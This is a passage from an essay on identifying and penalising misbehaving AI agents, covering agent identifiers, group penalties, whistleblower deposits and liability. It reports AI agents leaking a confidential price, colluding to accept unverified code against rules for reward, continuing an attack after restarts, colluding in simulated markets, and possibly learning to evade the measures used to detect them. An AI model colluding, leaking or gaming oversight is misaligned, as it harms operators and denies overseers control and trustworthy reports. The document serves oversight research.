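Identifying every agent could also expose the people who use them. An agent may have much more information about its user's purposes than a website normally gets. Flanagan contrasts a person who visits several airline websites with one who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If every service records the same agent identifier, the services could combine their records and learn all of these details. Flanagan adds that a service may need to check only that an agent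 has permission to do something, not who gave it that permission.

Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a chain of delegation records passed between companies can reveal everyone who took part earlier, as well as the size and structure of the work. Hashing a record keeps its contents private, but the receipt for it still reveals that something happened at a certain time.

Their draft suggests giving an agent a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the identifiers so only a chosen auditor can read them. Both would make it harder for services to track a user, but they would also hide connections that investigators need. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the July attack to its source partly because the same account and hostname appeared in both companies' records. If the attackers had appeared under unrelated identifiers at each company, the investigators would have needed help from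 someone able to match them.

The objection is weaker for the merger company's internal agents, whose work it already has the right to monitor. The company can give each instance a distinct identifier in its own logs and show outside services only a temporary one. It would then need to keep the list linking the two identifiers for at least as long as a leak might take to surface, even if the agents ran for only an hour.

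## What can be done when only the group is known

Suppose all the merger company's agents used one account, the leaked text carried no identifying marks, and the logs had gaps. The company knows that some of its thousand agents leaked the price but can't tell which. It can still act against the whole group, but whether it should depends on why it wanted to identify the leakers.

### What a name is for

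| Purpose | Is knowing the group enough? | What naming the instance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the conduct | Yes, if the company can halt every agent | Innocent agents can keep working |
| Revoking access | Yes, if it can replace every credential | The transcript may reveal stolen or newly made credentials |
| Repairing training | Often, because the copies share weights | The transcript contains the situation that led to the misconduct |
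| Assigning legal responsibility | Often, if one operator runs the whole group | It separates one operator's agents from another's |
| Deterring repetition | Only if the penalty affects something the agents or their operator care about | Agents that behave well escape the penalty |

Halting an agent requires much weaker evidence than blaming it. If 10 of the thousand agents colluded, there are 99 innocent agents for each colluder. Halting all thousand is worthwhile if a colluder left running would do more than 99 times as much harm as halting an innocent agent. OpenAI made this kind of choice in July when it shut down a whole family of models.

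Even a poor test can reduce the number of agents that need to be shut down. The test in the earlier example flagged about nine colluders and ten innocent agents. The company should halt these nineteen if a colluder does even slightly more harm than halting an innocent agent would. The other 981 include only one colluder, so halting them would be justified only if a colluder did about 980 times as much harm as halting an innocent agent would.

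### Blaming the copy or the model

One side of the dispute holds that copies with the same weights share dispositions, so any response should target the model or its operator. Replacing one copy would only give the next one the same opportunity. The UK institute's tests support this view, since every new copy of Mythos 5 that resumed the task continued the attack.

But those copies had also inherited the original's record. The other side points out that instances differ in task, context and role, so the company needs the responsible instance's record to find the cause and spare useful agents. Arbel and colleagues add that sanctioning the wrong AI doesn't deter the one that misbehaved.

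Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested how much collusion depends on the record. Two agents checked each other's code and were allowed to accept it only after reading the other's complete log. Their messages were too short to carry the log, so the rule required them to reject the code, but the reward favoured accepting it. For each of three models, Cahyono took 15 pairs whose agents had begun accepting each other's unverified work, saved their histories, and continued each history with one thing changed.

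When the reward stopped and a new copy of the same model replaced one agent, the new agent never accepted unverified work. The remaining agent still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The two agents had the same weights, so the difference came from what they remembered.

The choice of model mattered more while the reward continued. The table shows how often collusion formed again within five episodes.

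| Model | One colluder kept | Both agents fresh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Both sides are partly right, because the model and the incentive strongly affected whether collusion began, and memory kept it going after the incentive was gone.

An overseer who knew only that a pair had colluded could have wiped both agents' memories instead of guessing which one to replace. Once the reward had stopped, this ended the collusion in every case. When Cahyono deleted only the agents' chat, their private reflections or the reasons for their verdicts, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. Letting the agents send complete logs also worked, and they then accepted deliberately faulty code in only 2 of 135 cases.

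These results come from one kind of task, and accepting a summary is a mild offence when the rule is impossible to follow. A company that tries the same remedy should copy the transcripts before wiping anything, or it will destroy the evidence it needs to find the cause.

### Why sharing the reward fails

If the company can't see which agents misbehave, it could make each agent's reward depend on the group's result. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) identifies a basic limit on this approach, and *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof of it.

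Suppose three agents each check one part of a contract. A check takes 4 points of effort and adds 6 points to the value of the work, so every check is worth doing. The company sees only the total value, which is 18 if all three agents check and 12 if one doesn't. If the agents divide the total equally, one that skips its check loses 2 points of reward but saves 4 points of effort, so all three will skip.

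No other way of dividing the points solves the problem. Since the company can't tell who skipped, every agent's reward has to fall by at least 4 when the total drops from 18 to 12. Those cuts add up to at least 12, but the total falls by only 6.

In this simplified example, a suitable division would exist if each check added at least 12 points. In Holmström's theorem, agents can vary their effort gradually, which removes that exception. At the most efficient level, the last bit of effort takes exactly as much from an agent as it adds to the total. Deterring all *n* agents from slacking slightly would require their combined reward to fall by about *n* times the lost output.

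The theorem applies only if the agents share the whole output. If the total reaches 18, the company could instead pay each agent 5 points and keep the remaining 3. Otherwise, it would pay them nothing. An agent that skipped a check would then save 4 points but lose 5, so each agent does better by working as long as the others work. In effect, the company gets everyone to work by threatening to punish the whole group for one member's failure.

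### How group penalties go wrong

If one agent skips its check, the other two each spend 4 points of effort and receive nothing. In the merger case, 99% of the agents punished by a group penalty would be innocent.

A single agent that doesn't care about the bonus can also ruin the scheme by skipping its check, which denies the bonus to everyone. Once the others expect this, they have no reason to do their own checks. Group punishment for leaks has the same weakness, because an agent that expects the group to be punished anyway loses nothing more by leaking too.

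Group penalties can encourage members to watch one another and identify the culprit. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats: The Economics of Collective Punishment* (2023) notes that in the few articles on collective liability, writers praise these benefits and mostly ignore the drawbacks. One drawback is that innocent members gain a reason to hide misconduct. If an agent in the example discovers that a colleague skipped a check, it would lose its own 5 points by reporting the colleague but keep them by helping to fake the result. To avoid this, the company would have to exempt any agent that reported misconduct from the penalty.

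The company also has a conflict of interest. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, warn that whoever keeps the withheld money may be tempted to misbehave. In the example, the company keeps 3 points when everyone works but 12 when one agent skips. An agent is only 1 point better off working than skipping, so the company could profit by secretly giving it 2 points to skip.

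Rasmusen (1987) found in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that Holmström's remedy doesn't generally work for agents that dislike risk. For them, Rasmusen considers a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent after a bad result. It works in more cases than any other rule that shares out the whole output, but the agent it spares could be the guilty one.

### What penalties did in experiments

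AI agents don't all respond to incentives as Holmström's theory assumes. In an experiment from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent could either earn a reward for its own task or take a penalty to uncover a hazard in another agent's task. Uncovering the hazard always benefited the team, but when the penalty was 0.10, it benefited the agent only if the agent received more than 45% of the team's reward.

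GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below the break-even point and always paid when it was just above. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%, although both models could tell which choice earned more. A penalty might therefore change Sol's behaviour a lot and Fable's very little.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested penalties in a simulated market where two AI-run firms sold two products. The firms could collude by each taking over one product. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each set of rules:

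| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written ban on collusion | 44.4% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Fines started at 35% of a round's profits and could rise to 100%. However, the software that imposed them relied on much the same market measures that the researchers used to score collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those measures. The researchers also did not face the merger company's problem, because when two firms divide a market, there is no innocent third firm to punish by mistake.

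Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express deterrence as a simple condition. If *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* its size and *G* the gain from colluding, a self-interested agent will comply if

$$pS \ge G$$

If the merger company can name only one of ten colluders, and each is equally likely to be named, *p* is 0.1 and the penalty must be at least ten times the gain. Poor attribution therefore requires harsher penalties, which do more damage when the company accuses an innocent agent.

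Cahyono also tried deducting 10 points each time an agent accepted unverified work. The table shows how often both agents in a pair accepted.

| Model | No penalty | 10-point penalty | Penalty and a message naming the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The deduction only cancelled the usual reward for accepting, so a larger deduction might have worked better. For GPT-6-Luna, learning what it had done wrong seems to have mattered more than losing the points.

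### Rewarding agents that report

Competition authorities often break up cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar scheme for AI agents, in which the first to report collusion gets the largest benefit and later ones get smaller benefits. They also suggest whistleblower agents that are rewarded only for finding collusion.

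In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reporting scheme in which every agent pays a deposit. An agent that reports a coalition before the coalition does harm receives the other members' deposits. The reporting agent must also put down a second deposit, which it loses if the report proves false.

With no deposit, every model Liu and colleagues tested colluded all the time. With the models' randomness turned off, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 points, equal to the pay for ten tasks, and DeepSeek at 2,000. At the highest randomness setting, only deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 brought collusion close to zero in all the models. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%. Liu and colleagues also report that the scheme fully restored the group's performance, but the simulations behind that result included a whistleblower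 by design and don't measure how often agents would report collusion.

The scheme's protection against false reports is weaker than it looks. An agent that falsely accuses nine others gains nine deposits if the overseer believes it and loses one if not, so lying pays on average if the overseer accepts more than one such report in ten. Raising the deposit doesn't change this threshold, because the reward rises in the same proportion, although Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit prevents false reports.

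Their scheme also pays nothing for reports made after the harm is done, to stop agents from profiting twice. The merger company would learn of the leak too late to offer a reward under this rule, but it could still offer immunity.

Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards, or punish members that report. Agents that fell into collusion without recognising it would have nothing to confess. Immunity also gives little incentive to agents willing to be sacrificed for their coalition. The coalition could choose one member to confess and have it name only expendable members.

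### Penalising something that can be copied

Idowu and colleagues describe an "attribution problem" in which an audit may establish that agents colluded without revealing which agent, component or training decision was responsible. "Identity fluidity" makes penalties harder to enforce even when the overseer knows whom to punish. A developer whose "Model A" is banned could change 1% of it and release it as "Model A.1" with a clean record.

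Proposed sanctions include lowering an agent's score, restricting its tools or communication, and excluding it from the system. Lowering the score during training can change the model's weights and so affect every later copy. In a running agent, a lower score is only information in that agent's context, which a reset would erase. Taking away tools works even if the agent doesn't care about being punished, as long as it can't get them back through a new copy or another agent's credentials.

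Arbel and colleagues would instead penalise a group that shares resources. They propose an "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AIs, which would hold money and computing power in its own name. A fine would reduce the resources available to all the AIs that run it, so a court would not need to identify which copy was responsible. If the AIs want to keep those resources, they would also have a reason to exclude agents likely to misbehave. However, an A-corp would act through a digital certificate, and anyone who stole it could get the wrong group fined.

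Other measures don't require identifying a culprit. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits, in which investigators replay past episodes with some communication removed to see whether the coordination persists. They also suggest changing how agents interact, for example by having them submit decisions simultaneously, showing each agent different information, or regularly changing which agents work together. These changes can also hinder honest cooperation and make it harder to report misconduct.

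Their suggestion to mix different models has less support. They cite research in which diversity reduced collusion, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. When Cahyono replaced one colluder with a different model while the reward continued, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs.

### When the operator is liable anyway

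The merger company runs all thousand agents, so someone who lost money because of the leak may not need to know which one was responsible. Identifying the agent matters more when the suspects have different operators, or when liability depends on what the operator knew or could have prevented.

*Operational Agency* (2026) describes how existing rules might not make the user of an autonomous agent liable when the agent infringes copyright. A general instruction may not prove that the user knew about the specific infringement, and a user who can't supervise the agent's actions may not be liable for them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent may have no identifiable owner to hold responsible.

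If several operators' agents acted together, a court might not know whose agent caused the harm. Courts facing this problem have sometimes held a whole group liable, such as a surgical team that left a sponge in a patient, partly to make those who know what happened speak up. Operators of AI agents may know much less than surgeons do about what happened, so this reasoning would apply less well to them.

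Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was at fault. The merger company could not avoid liability in California just by saying that an agent had acted on its own, but the claimant would still have to show that the company's agents caused the loss.
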